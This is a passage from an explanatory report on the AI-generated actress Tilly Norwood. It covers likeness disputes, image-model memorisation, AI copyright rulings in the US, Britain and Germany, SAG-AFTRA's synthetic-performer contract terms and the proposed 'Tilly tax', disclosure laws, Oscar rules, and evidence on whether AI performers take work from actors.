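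Monroe's evidence is a resemblance that other people also noticed. Nobody has published a photograph of her that matches the medieval picture in pose, lighting or background, which would be much stronger evidence, and she has no known connection with Particle6. Another of Equity's cases is firmer on this last point, because the voice-over artist Gayanne Potter did record for the speech company Readspeaker. She believes it used those recordings to make "Iona", the synthetic voice in ScotRail's train announcements. Readspeaker says it has a contract with her, so that dispute is largely about what she agreed to.

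A request under data protection law might not help an actress much. Particle6 could truthfully answer that it holds no data about her even if one of its suppliers had trained a model on her showreel. She would have to ask each supplier, and a supplier might be unable to find her among millions of unlabelled videos.

### How a new face can look like a real person

Fortune (2025) reported that the actor Mara Wilson asked about "the hundreds of living young women whose faces were composited together" to make the character. She is right that the face derives partly from many real ones, but "composited" suggests that software cut out their features and joined them. Image models instead learn how features vary and which tend to occur together, and can then draw combinations that appeared in no training picture.

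As a rough model, suppose a face has 20 features, each with five recognisable variants. That allows about 95 trillion faces, more than 10,000 for every person alive, so most of them belong to nobody. But people notice a likeness from far fewer features. Eight features allow only 390,625 combinations. If four million British women in their twenties were spread evenly across those, about ten would share each combination.

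A generated face can therefore match nobody exactly and still look to several women like their own. Some kinds of face are more common than others, and van der Velden was looking for a girl-next-door face, which probably has more lookalikes than an unusual one. The character's face also changes slightly from picture to picture, which gives it more chances to resemble someone new.

Image models sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data. In 2023, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested the image model Stable Diffusion with the captions of 350,000 pictures that occurred especially often in its training data. They generated 500 images for each caption and found that the model had copied about 100 training pictures almost exactly. One was a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, which the model reproduced when given a caption containing her name.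 Most of the copied pictures had appeared in the data at least 100 times.

An image model is therefore much more likely to copy a famous person with thousands of near-identical publicity photographs than Monroe, particularly if nobody typed Monroe's name. Using a reference picture would be a far easier way to copy her, because the model's input would include her face. Particle6 denies using one, and its records of how it made the medieval picture would be the best evidence of whether it did.

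Van der Velden told The Hollywood Reporter that a model does not draw on a person's data unless the prompt asks for that person. The Kardashian lookalikes are evidence against this, since none of the prompts Brodesser-Akner quotes mentions Kardashian. A description of long dark hair and symmetrical features was apparently enough to lead the software towards a face that appeared very often in its training data.

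The law in Britain has no specific protection for a person's likeness, as the law firm Macfarlanes' *Protect yourself at all times* explains, so Monroe might not win a case there even if the resemblance were clear. A celebrity can sometimes sue for "passing off" by showing that the public wrongly believed they had endorsed a product, but this is difficult for an actor most of the public does not yet know.

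American law can give performers more protection. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement in which a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown stood beside a letter board like hers. The robot did not have her face, but viewers knew it represented her. Yasmin Sobhanian, writing for Loyola Law School's entertainment law review, suggests that actors might also sue if their identifiable image appears in training data. This would take the law much further, because White's complaint was about what the public saw.

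### Fair use in the American courts

Developers copy works to train AI models on them. In the United States, the main question is whether that copying is "fair use", which needs no permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware rejected the defence in the publisher Thomson Reuters' case against Ross Intelligence. Ross had copied Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to build a competing search tool, which was not generative AI. Ross appealed.

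Two judges in San Francisco ruled for developers of language models that June, in cases brought by authors. William Alsup held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. The Ankler reasonably cites the settlement as an example of AI companies asking for forgiveness instead of permission, but the money was for the pirated books, not for training itself. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

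The two judges also disagreed over an argument much like van der Velden's best one. She told Broadcast International that when she employs a director, she doesn't ask whether they have paid to license everything that trained them. Alsup similarly compared AI training to schoolchildren learning to write well by reading. Chhabria thought the analogy was poor because a child who learns to write is nothing like a product that lets one person produce countless rival works.

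Chhabria's view fits video models better. A director who has learned from other people's films may make a new one every few years, while a video model can produce scenes for thousands of customers at once. But he also required evidence of lost sales, which film owners would have to provide.

Those rulings concerned text. As of early December 2026, the US Supreme Court had not ruled on AI training, and no American court is known to have decided whether a developer may train a video model on films without permission.

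Lawsuits by Hollywood studios could produce an answer. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), Disney, Warner Bros. and others filed three suits in June and September 2025 against the image generator Midjourney and the Chinese video company MiniMax. The suits mainly concern the generators' output, such as recognisable studio characters, but also allege that the companies copied protected works without permission.

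A court ruling on the output of AI models would hardly affect Tilly Norwood, because nobody has accused Particle6 of copying a studio's character. A ruling against how the models are trained could matter much more, though the obvious defendants would be the models' developers. Particle6's main risk is generating something recognisable by accident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported a warning that studios using AI face claims from people who see their own likeness in the result, because the training data is a "black box" and even the developer cannot say where an image came from.

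### Getty Images and British copyright policy

Britain has no general fair-use defence, and its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. So a company that trained a commercial video model in Britain on unlicensed films would probably infringe copyright, but developers can train in other countries instead.

The photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court ruled on the narrower question of whether the finished model was itself an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that it was not, because the model's weights do not store the pictures. She allowed Getty to appeal on that question. Getty won only a limited point about its trade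 marks, which had appeared as watermarks on some generated images.

A week after that judgment, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of memorised song lyrics. The rulings differ partly because simple prompts had made OpenAI's models reproduce the lyrics. An actor who wanted to rely on the German reasoning would need to get Veo 3 or Seedance to reproduce a recognisable performance, not just show that the performance had been in the training data.

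The British government proposed in December 2024 to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. It retreated after protests from musicians, writers and film-makers, and said in March 2026 that it no longer had a preferred option. Parliament does not appear to have changed the rules on training since. A report from the University of Cambridge recommends making developers disclose where their data came from. That would help Monroe more than a new right to payment, because she currently cannot find out whether developers used her work.

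### Why actors may have no claim even where a studio does

Copyright in a film normally belongs to the company that produced it. In the United States, a film is usually a "work made for hire", which makes the producer the legal author. The actor Cindy Lee Garcia claimed copyright in her own five-second performance after a producer deceived her about the film and dubbed her lines so that they insulted the Prophet Muhammad. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that she had no separate copyright in the performance and could not use copyright law to make Google take the film off YouTube.

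British law treats the producer and the principal director as a film's authors. Actors have separate rights over recordings of their performances, including a right to control copying, but they commonly sign these rights over in their contracts. Neither country's copyright law protects mannerisms such as a way of pausing or raising an eyebrow, so an actor has no copyright claim over a model that has learned only those mannerisms.

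If courts made Google pay for every film it trained on, most of the money would go to studios. Van der Velden makes a similar point about the public, telling The Hollywood Reporter that people whose data went into the models "won't see any of that money". She has an interest in saying so, but she is probably right, unless actors' contracts entitle them to a share. When Disney agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 of its characters to OpenAI, the deal excluded actors' faces and voices. The exclusion protected the actors from imitation, but the deal also showed that a studio can license what it owns in a film without them.

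The Cambridge report also recommends that Britain ratify the Beijing Treaty, a 2012 agreement on performers' rights in film and television. Britain already gives performers the right to be credited for live performances and sound recordings and to object to distortion of them. The treaty would extend these rights to films. It would help an actor whose scene somebody altered with AI more than one whose scene was among millions in a training set.

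Van der Velden claims copyright in her character. She told Priestley that Tilly Norwood's pictures, videos and voice are all protected, and that anyone who uploaded a picture of the character to Veo 3 as a reference would be "using a copyrighted image". She based this claim on the human effort involved. US law does not grant copyright merely for effort, and the US Copyright Office says that prompts alone do not generally make a person the author of the result, though editing and motion capture may. She expects people to respect the rights she claims in a picture when they use a model trained on other people's work, very probably without most of those people's permission.

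### The permission behind the AI Val Kilmer

The makers of *As Deep as the Grave* knew whom to ask for consent. Val Kilmer agreed years ago to play Father Fintan, a role they built much of the film around, but had to withdraw at the last minute because of his health. According to Newsday, they shot the film without the character instead of recasting the role. They later decided the story needed Father Fintan and approached Kilmer's children, Mercedes and Jack.

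The film-makers discussed the result in April 2026 at CinemaCon, the cinema owners' convention in Las Vegas. The Business Journal (2026) reported that Kilmer's estate had given permission, was being paid and had supplied archive footage. The producer John Voorhees said they had followed the actors union's guidelines, which he summarized as "consent, compensation and collaboration". In a statement quoted by Hola!, Mercedes Kilmer said her father had viewed new technologies "with optimism". He had used AI to recreate his own voice after losing it to throat cancer.

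None of these accounts mentions Kilmer consenting to an AI performance. He agreed to play the part in person, and he chose to have his voice recreated while he could still judge the result. His family can reasonably infer that he would have approved, but they can't be certain. The director, Coerte Voorhees, was careful not to call the AI performance Kilmer's and said that Kilmer "influenced" it, according to the Daily Herald.

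Van der Velden told Webb that Particle6 would need to get an estate's explicit consent and pay it before recreating a dead actor. Ideally, she said, the actor would have agreed before dying. Kilmer's estate consented to the Kilmer film and was paid, but Kilmer himself apparently had not agreed to it before he died.

The arrangement with Kilmer's estate is still much clearer than anything behind Tilly Norwood, but the estate could consent only on Kilmer's behalf. If the film-makers used a general video model, it was also trained on the work of performers who had no connection to *As Deep as the Grave*. The union's complaint about training data applies to those performers as well as to the actors behind *Misaligned*.

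## What union contracts and laws require when a producer uses a synthetic performer

SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract contains rules written for characters like Tilly Norwood, but they bind only producers that have signed it. Particle6 is not publicly known to have done so, so the studio can probably make *Misaligned* in London without notifying the American union, unless it wants to hire the union's members or finds an American co-producer. Most of the laws that might apply cover advertisements or copies of real people, not invented characters in feature films.

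### The definition in the 2023 contract

The actors union won its first rules on synthetic performers in the contract that ended its 2023 strike. Under that contract, a digitally created figure is a synthetic performer only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The producer intends it to give the clear impression of a human performer, and it does, but it isn't recognisable as any particular one.
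- No human being voices it.
- It is not a digital replica.
- The producer has not employed a human performer in the role for that film.

The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the definition in much the same terms and specifies that generative AI creates the figure. The 2026 contract drops the word "performer" and calls such a figure a "Synthetic". This fits the union's view that only people perform, which the union had already written into its commercials contract.

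A producer that wants to use a synthetic performer in place of a human one must notify SAG-AFTRA and give it a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration". The union's bulletin for members, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), points out that "consideration" is a legal term with a broader meaning than pay. The union could presumably ask a producer to hire more actors for other parts, for example. The duty to bargain in good faith doesn't oblige either side to agree, and the 2023 contract didn't specify what the producer would owe if they failed to, though the bulletin makes the union's right sound like a veto when it discusses what happens if the union "grants consent".

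A separate rule applies when a producer includes a performer's name and a facial feature in a prompt to a generative system. If the resulting character has recognisably that performer's eyes, nose, ears or mouth, the producer needs the performer's consent, and the performer can bargain over terms. The early versions of Tilly Norwood that looked like Kim Kardashian would probably not have triggered this rule, since Kardashian's name is not in any of the published prompts.

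### Would the lead in *Misaligned* count as synthetic?

If Particle6 generates the lead's face and voice from prompts and hires nobody for the part, the character fits the definition of a synthetic performer quite well. The only real doubt is whether it gives the "clear impression" of a human performer, since many viewers now know that Tilly Norwood is software, and in the film she is an AI being. But the condition seems to be about how the character looks, and Particle6 has worked hard to make it look like a woman in her twenties. The studio would have a better argument that the condition isn't met if van der Velden had kept her early idea of a half-robot character.

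Hiring a voice actor would take the character outside the definition, since a character voiced by a live performer "is not a 'synthetic performer,'" according to the union's bulletin. The voice actor would be the performer in the role, with the pay and protections that the contract gives to voice work. A voice that software copies from someone's recordings is a harder case. Nobody speaks the lines, but if listeners can recognise the person, the voice may be a digital replica, which would require that person's consent.

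The definition does not mention movement. Whether a motion-captured character counts as synthetic depends on whether the producer employs the motion-capture performer in the role. If Particle6 hired van der Velden to play the lead, as she did in the test scenes, the character would not be a synthetic performer, even if software generated its entire voice. The commercials contract has no such employment condition, so the same combination of human movement and a software voice would still count as synthetic in an advertisement.

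The condition about employment also seems to leave a gap. Read literally, it requires only that a human be hired for the role in that film, however little of the role that person performs. A producer could hire someone for two days of motion capture, generate the other 58 days' worth of scenes from prompts and say that the part had a human performer. The prompted scenes would not obviously be a replica of that person either, because the character has a different face. An arbitrator might well treat such a hiring as a sham, but the union would have to bring the case.

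Briony Monroe, a Scottish actor, believes the character was based on her. If the face were recognisable as hers, the character would not meet the definition of a synthetic performer. It would be closer to a digital replica, and a signatory producer would need Monroe's agreement.

### How an American contract could reach a London film

In its September 2025 statement, the union did not say that Particle6 had signed its contract. The studio's best reason to sign would be to hire union members for the rest of the cast. SAG-AFTRA members may not work anywhere in the world for producers that have not signed. They also may not consent to the use of their digital replicas in work that no union contract covers, according to the union's summary of its commercials contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). If Van der Velden's "top talent" belong to the union, they could not let their digital twins appear in *Misaligned*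 unless the film came under a union contract. If Particle6 signed so that it could use a union member in a supporting role, it would also have to notify the union about Norwood, the synthetic lead.

If a signatory American studio co-produced the film, the same duties could apply, depending on which company actually made it. Studios often set up a separate company for each production, and the contract mainly covers work in the United States and performers hired there for work abroad. Lawyers could dispute whether a part generated in London replaced anyone the contract would have covered. A studio that only bought the finished film for distribution would be even less likely to have these duties, because it would not have made anything with a synthetic performer.

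Even a producer that has signed the union contract could argue that its rules do not apply to this lead. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the contract covers a synthetic in "a human role that would otherwise be performed by a human". Tilly is not human in the story, though the union could reply that human actors often play artificial beings. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects producers to argue, among other justifications, that a character is "itself synthetic". That suggests the union would still expect notice and would want to bargain over the point.

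### The "Tilly tax"

In January 2026, before that year's contract talks began, *Variety* reported that SAG-AFTRA was considering a royalty that studios would pay into a union fund when they used synthetic actors instead of humans. The report, quoted in Slashdot's *Unable To Stop AI, SAG-AFTRA Mulls a Studio Tax On Digital Performers* (2026), said that Tilly Norwood had "crystallized AI fears last fall" and that the 2023 protections could not stop such characters from taking actors' jobs. People soon called the proposed royalty the "Tilly tax", although no government would have collected it.

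The union already had a payment of this kind in its commercials contract, which took effect in April 2025, three months before the character first appeared in public. The contract bars advertisers from using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". An advertiser that does so anyway must pay the benefit funds everything a human would have earned in the role. If the use is permitted and at least one human performer appears on camera in the same commercial, the advertiser pays one and a half session fees into the funds, along with benefit contributions and any fees for showing the commercial. If no human appears, the two sides bargain over the amount.

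If a session fee were $800, for example, and benefit contributions were 23.5%, the contract's standard rate, a human performer would cost $988 for the session. The payment for a synthetic would be $1,482, plus the cost of generating it. Fees for showing the commercial would be extra in both cases. An advertiser would save nothing on the performer's session by using a synthetic, but might still want one for a shot that no person could do.

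For films, the union wanted to change producers' incentives in a similar way. Swezey described the aim as making AI characters cost as much as real actors, and quoted Crabtree-Ireland as saying, "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans." TheWrap described the expected proposal more exactly, as a payment equal to what the producer would have paid a union member for the role. The invented figures below show why the difference matters. They assume a supporting role that would earn the actor $100,000, a union minimum of $20,000 for the same work, and a $30,000 cost to generate the character.

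| Choice | Actor's pay | Generating the character | Payment to the fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actor | $100,000 | – | – | $100,000 |
| AI character, no tax | – | $30,000 | – | $30,000 |
| AI character, tax equal to the actor's pay | – | $30,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| AI character, tax equal to the union minimum | – | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

Without a tax, the producer saves $70,000 by using the AI character instead of the actor. A tax of exactly that amount would make the two cost the same. A tax equal to the actor's full pay would make the AI character more expensive, whatever it costs to generate, while a tax at the union minimum would leave most of the saving in place.

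The tax also doesn't offset the producer's other savings. If using the AI character let the producer cut another $40,000 from travel, sets and overtime, the character would cost $90,000 in total even with the full tax, and would again be cheaper than the actor. As software improves, those savings may matter more than one performer's fee.

A lead role like the one in *Misaligned* would be especially hard to tax. Pay for leading roles ranges from the union minimum to many millions of dollars, so the tax would depend on which actor one imagined in the part. Particle6 could say it would have hired an unknown actor, and nobody could disprove it.

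### What the studios agreed to instead

The talks ended without a tax on synthetic performers. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, considered the tax a nonstarter. They said synthetic performers were still only hypothetical for the studios, which dislike setting terms for a technology before anyone has used it much. The union might reply that the tax would cost the studios nothing if they don't plan to use synthetic performers.

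Negotiations ran from 9 February to 15 March, paused while the studios negotiated with the writers, and resumed on 27 April. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The union got a test and a procedure for the use of synthetic performers instead of a price on it. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reported that the deal rests on a principle "strongly favoring human performances". Producers state that they do not intend to cast a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.

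The producer has to show that value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. Crabtree-Ireland thinks the second comparison narrows the exception greatly, because he sees "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". For instance, if a stunt is too dangerous for a person, the union will ask why a replica of a consenting, paid member could not do it.

A producer that wants to go ahead with a synthetic performer must follow a fixed schedule of notice and bargaining. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process, including any arbitration, to take about a month. If the union wins in arbitration, it can seek damages beyond the wages a human would have earned. This is probably the most important change from 2023, because a studio would risk little by using a synthetic performer if damages were limited to those wages.

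Nobody has defined "significant additional value", however. Critics inside the union consider the phrase too vague to enforce and expect studios to test it, RedShark News reported. The published summaries also do not mention a ban on using synthetic performers to save money, which the commercials contract has. A cheaper performer does not obviously add value to the film itself, but a studio could argue that the savings paid for better sets or a longer shoot.

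Crabtree-Ireland considers the vagueness useful. He told TheWrap that companies feel the uncertainty too and that it "is itself a deterrent". Its strength depends on the studio's chance of losing and the damages it would pay. In the example above, a studio that used the AI character without a tax would save $70,000. If it expected to pay $150,000 when it lost, it would still come out ahead on average as long as its chance of losing was below about 47%. With damages of $100,000, that threshold would rise to 70%. The full tax would instead have left it $30,000 worse off every time. These sums exclude legal fees, delay and bad publicity, all of which favour the actor, but they suggest that the agreement will deter studios about as well as the tax only if arbitrators interpret the test strictly. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, sees a benefit in settling the terms on real projects,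 which could give the next contract something more concrete to build on.

*Misaligned* would be an awkward first case for the union because Particle6, if it had to pass the test, would probably have a better argument than most producers. Crabtree-Ireland's own list of likely justifications includes a synthetic character, and much of the film's appeal is that an AI plays one. A replica of a human actor could also play Tilly, but the film would then lose its main selling point.

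The 2026 agreement would also affect any digital twins in the supporting cast. A producer that has signed it must now pay at least the daily minimum to use an actor's existing replica if someone else created it. The actor also gets residuals (further payments when a film is shown again) if performing in person would earn them. The previous contract required the actor's consent but left the fee open to negotiation. For films that start shooting from July 2027, a producer will also need consent to have a replica speak the actor's lines in another language.

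The union got less on training data. A producer that sells an outside company the right to train a commercial AI system on its films must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss payment, but it does not have to agree to any.

Members ratified the contract on 4 June 2026, with 91.42% of voters in favour. Turnout was 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so just under 18% of eligible members voted for it. The result is weak evidence of enthusiasm, though members could have turned out to reject the deal if the loss of the tax had alarmed them.

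The contract runs until 30 June 2030. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the studios proposed four years instead of the usual three for stability. Four years is a long time in this field, since the video models that Particle6 used for its first sketch were new in 2025. In 2029, the union may have to apply a phrase that was untested when it signed to that year's software.

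### New York's disclosure law and the NO FAKES Act

New York has a law specifically about synthetic performers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it took effect in June 2026. Anyone who makes an advertisement and knows that it contains a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which are small amounts for a large advertiser. Like the union's definition, the law's covers a figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as a real one.

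New York's disclosure law for synthetic performers in advertisements does not apply to *Misaligned* itself, because a feature film is not an advertisement. Trailers and posters are advertisements, but the law exempts promotion for films and other expressive works if the synthetic performer appears in the promotion much as it does in the work. A trailer with Tilly in it should need no label. If the character appeared in a New York advertisement for shampoo, the advertiser would have to disclose that the performer is synthetic.

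California legislators have considered a similar bill, SB 1050, the AI Advertisement Integrity Act, which is also about advertisements. SAG-AFTRA supported it, and a representative spoke for it in Sacramento. It is unclear whether the bill became law.

The NO FAKES Act, the likeness bill that Sean Astin promoted in Washington, would apply to films, but it protects real people. It would make companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica (Donaldson, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by early December.

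The sponsors of the No Fakes Act intend it to address deepfakes. In her office's press release, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn speaks of scammers and online predators who exploit a person's voice or likeness without permission. The 2025 version of the bill, quoted in the encyclopedia article *No Fakes Act*, covered a highly realistic representation "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". If the 2026 version keeps that wording, it will not cover Tilly Norwood unless the character's face is recognisably a real person's.

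Monroe would have to show that people readily identify the character as her, which requires more than a resemblance that some Instagram users noticed. If she could, she could also pursue an American company that released the film, because liability covers distribution. That company might be easier to sue in the United States than a studio in London.

### Rules for a London production

British law does not appear to require film-makers to notify anyone or label a film when its lead is synthetic. The closest British equivalent to the American contract is Equity's November 2026 agreement with Pact, but even if Equity's members voted for it, it may have limited force over a fully generated character. British law presumes that a union and employers cannot enforce a collective agreement against each other in court unless it says in writing that they can. The terms usually take effect through individual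 performers' contracts. If Particle6 cast human actors in *Misaligned* on Equity terms, those actors could enforce whatever the agreement says about scanning and replicas. Nobody would have such a contract for a lead generated from prompts, so Equity might have to rely on pressure from the rest of the cast.

A European release could bring the film under the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2026, the Act has required those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The duty is lighter for evidently fictional or artistic work, and a line in the credits might be enough. Whether the duty applies to Tilly Norwood is debatable, because the Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A generated street in a real city might meet that definition more easily than Norwood does. Particle6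 could easily comply, since it has good reason to advertise that its star is AI.

### Could Tilly Norwood win an Oscar?

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, said in 2025 that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination, but that voters should consider how central humans were to the creative work. In 2026 it adopted stricter rules for the acting categories. For the 2027 ceremony, a performance is eligible only if the role appears in the film's official billing and a human demonstrably performed it, with their consent.

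These rules cover films released in 2026, so *Misaligned* would come under a later version. If the Academy keeps the requirement, a lead generated from prompts could not receive an acting nomination. The film could still compete in other categories if it found a distributor and had a qualifying run in American cinemas. The rules also require an eligible screenplay to have a human author, so Particle6 would have to be careful if it again used ChatGPT to help with the script, as it did for the 2025 sketch.

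If van der Velden performed Tilly through motion capture and the film credited her, she could argue that she met the Academy's requirement, but she would need to show how much of the on-screen performance was hers. Academy voters have never nominated anyone for a motion-captured role, including Andy Serkis as Gollum. Any nomination would go to van der Velden under her own name, so to compete for the prize the studio would have to say publicly that she had played its AI actress in front of a camera.

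## Whether AI leads would take work from actors

An AI lead takes work from an actor only if the producer would otherwise have hired one. A producer has reason to use an AI character instead if it is cheaper, counting the pay of everyone who creates it, and if it doesn't lose more at the box office than it saves. *Misaligned* doesn't yet provide evidence on either point, because Particle6 has published no budget and audiences can't watch the film. The available evidence is the studio's own claims, a few figures from other AI films, surveys of viewers and some data on how much work actors have.

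### What AI saves, and on what

Particle6 has given several figures for savings. According to IBTimes UK, the company said AI performers could eventually cut film-making costs by up to 50%. Its website advertises savings of up to 80% "without compromising quality", and Resident's *Particle6* (2025) reports a claim of up to 90%. These figures may refer to different kinds of work, since the studio also makes documentaries and advertising. None comes with a named production, a conventional budget for comparison or a list of the costs covered. Software suppliers promise even more. *This AI tech founder wants to kill the $200m Movie* (Dean, 2026), an interview with Nikola Todorovic, co-founder of the AI film-making tool Flow Studio, gives a figure of 95% in its headline.

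Few budgets for whole AI films are available, and they range from thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Indian newspapers reported that *Love You*, a 95-minute Kannada-language film without human actors, cost about a million rupees, or $12,000, in 2025. *Critterz*, an animated feature that uses OpenAI's tools, has a reported budget of less than $30 million and took nine months to write, storyboard and animate, according to National Research Group and TheWrap's *2026 In the Frame* (2026). TheWrap points out that this is far less than a Pixar film costs. But the Latvian film-makers behind *Flow* made their Oscar-winning animated feature without generative AI for roughly €3.5 million, so a low budget doesn't prove that AI lowered it. AI in animation mostly saves the work of animators, and the makers of *Critterz* planned to hire human actors for the voices.

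Even a one-man AI film takes a lot of labour. Kévin Mendiboure spent 242 hours, or about six working weeks, on his short film *Catacombs* and generated 3,229 shots, according to *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026). He had had the idea for ten years but considered the film "unmakeable", so it probably didn't take a job from any actor.

Van der Velden took about a month to make Particle6's first sketch, which is two minutes long. As a rough guide, a 90-minute film made at that speed would take one person 45 months, or a team of 30 about six weeks. If viewers accepted the quality of a 2025 sketch, labour would not make an AI feature expensive. But van der Velden wants something much better, and her insistence on human craft is hard to reconcile with savings of 80%.

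Much of the saving also comes from things other than replacing the lead. Pierrepont lists savings on actors' salaries, scheduling conflicts, insurance against illness and injury, and travel to locations, and adds that AI can produce establishing shots and cutaways for "pennies on the dollar". A producer could generate the castle and the establishing shots and still hire a human lead. The saving that matters for displacement is therefore the extra saving from generating the lead as well. If an unknown actor would earn $300,000 in a $10 million film, replacing them would save 3% of the budget, minus the cost of generating the character. Replacing a star would save much more, but producers pay stars because they sell tickets, and an AI character would have to sell tickets too.

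### Jobs at Particle6

Van der Velden says the character creates work. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Particle6's workforce had grown sixfold in six months. CBS News also reported sixfold growth, but measured it from when van der Velden "leaned into AI", and said the new staff included actors. Also in July, the studio said its in-house team had more than 30 people, according to Drop Media. If that team is the result of the sixfold growth, the studio started with about five people and added about 25.

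That helps those 25 people, but the actors union alone has about 160,000 members. Particle6 has not said how many of the new staff are actors, whether they have permanent jobs, or whether their work involves acting. One hire it named, the brand designer Sarina Da Costa Gomez, became its first executive creative director in March 2026, according to Bhavnani (2026), in *Particle6 appoints Da Costa Gomez as Executive Creative Director*. An actor who lost a part to an AI character could not easily move into a job like that.

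*Misaligned* may employ some actors. Van der Velden told Reuters that "very well-known Hollywood directors, writers, actors" were working on it and that she was keeping their names private because of a possible backlash. Her claim can't be checked until she names them, but if it is true, the film would create parts that would not exist without the character.

She argues that cheaper production will lead to more productions across the industry. In a 2025 interview, Drop Media's *You Won’t Need a Crew to Make a Hit Show*, she said that broadcasters could now "greenlight more shows, create more jobs". She also called the old model of a production company with dozens of staff unfit for purpose, though her own company had dozens of staff a year later. According to the headline of Screen Daily's *Tilly Norwood creator on "fascinating" backlash*, she predicts a threefold increase in production.

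Actors could earn less in total even if more films were made. Suppose producers spend $100 million a year and actors get 20% of it. If costs fall by two-thirds, the same money pays for three times as many films. But if actors get only 5% of each new budget, their total pay falls from $20 million to $5 million. They would avoid that loss only if they kept their share or if producers spent much more in total. Total spending could rise, since cheap tools let people like Mendiboure make films they could not have made before, but such people tend not to have much money for actors.

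Van der Velden also compares AI with photography, which did not stop people painting. But within a few decades, photography had taken most of the work of miniature portrait painters. She was more cautious when she told FEED (2026), "I can't say it's absolutely not going to change the industry."

### How much work actors have now

Many American actors are short of work. Fuster (2026), in *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance*, describes union members struggling to pay their dues and qualify for the union's health plan as job opportunities decline. Astin told them in October 2026 that "no agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch".

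Only about 14% of members qualify for the plan, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report cited in the World Socialist Web Site's *SAG-AFTRA bureaucracy purges the rank-and-file* (2026). That is some 22,400 people. To qualify in 2026, a member needs $28,090 in union earnings over a set period, or 108 days of work. But the low share is weak evidence of AI's effect, because it was about the same before AI video was good enough to use. During the 2023 strike, union negotiators put it at around 13%, with a threshold of $26,470. Many members have always acted only occasionally and supported themselves with other jobs.

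The decline in production also began too early for AI video to have caused it. FilmLA, which handles filming permits in the Los Angeles area, counted 36,792 days of location shooting in 2022 and 23,480 in 2024, a fall of 36%. Google did not release Veo 3 until 2025. Strikes stopped much of the work in 2023, and much of it did not return. The World Socialist Web Site blames debt, mergers and the end of the streaming companies' spending race. The site is published by a socialist party and is hostile to both the studios and the union's leaders, so it had no reason to avoid accusing the studios of replacing people with AI.

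Some productions moved to countries with generous tax incentives, including Britain and Canada. When a shoot moves to London, a Los Angeles actor loses a supporting part, but a London actor may get it. If an AI character played the part, neither actor would get it. Counts of shooting days in one city do not show whether actors lost work to relocation or to AI.

Luminate's *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (March 2026) found that AI video had not "meaningfully displaced movies and shows", though its effect on the workforce remained a central concern. The large studios have mostly invested in work behind the camera. Netflix, for example, is spending up to $600 million on InterPositive, Ben Affleck's start-up for editing, lighting and backgrounds, according to TheWrap. National Research Group and TheWrap also report that Lionsgate and Disney have had trouble building their own AI tools. This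 is good evidence that AI leads have taken little work from actors so far, but weaker evidence about smaller parts, because a producer who generates a crowd instead of hiring extras leaves no record of the lost jobs.

### Extras, voices and advertisements

The financial case for AI is much stronger for crowds than for leads. In October 2025, the investor Kevin O'Leary, who was promoting his acting debut in *Marty Supreme*, said that AI extras could save millions of dollars, according to Duke University. That is plausible for a large film. If 150 extras each earned $250 a day for 20 days, their pay alone would total $750,000, more than twice what the unknown lead earned in the example above. Extras also don't draw audiences to a film. In the survey by National Research Group and TheWrap, 51% of viewers accepted AI extras in crowd scenes and 36% did not, while 24% accepted an AI main character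 and 64% did not.

Software has filled out crowds since *The Lord of the Rings*, so background actors were already losing some work to it. But generative tools make digital crowds affordable for lower-budget productions too. Days of background work can count towards the 108 days that qualify a union member for health cover, so an actor could lose that cover without losing any speaking parts.

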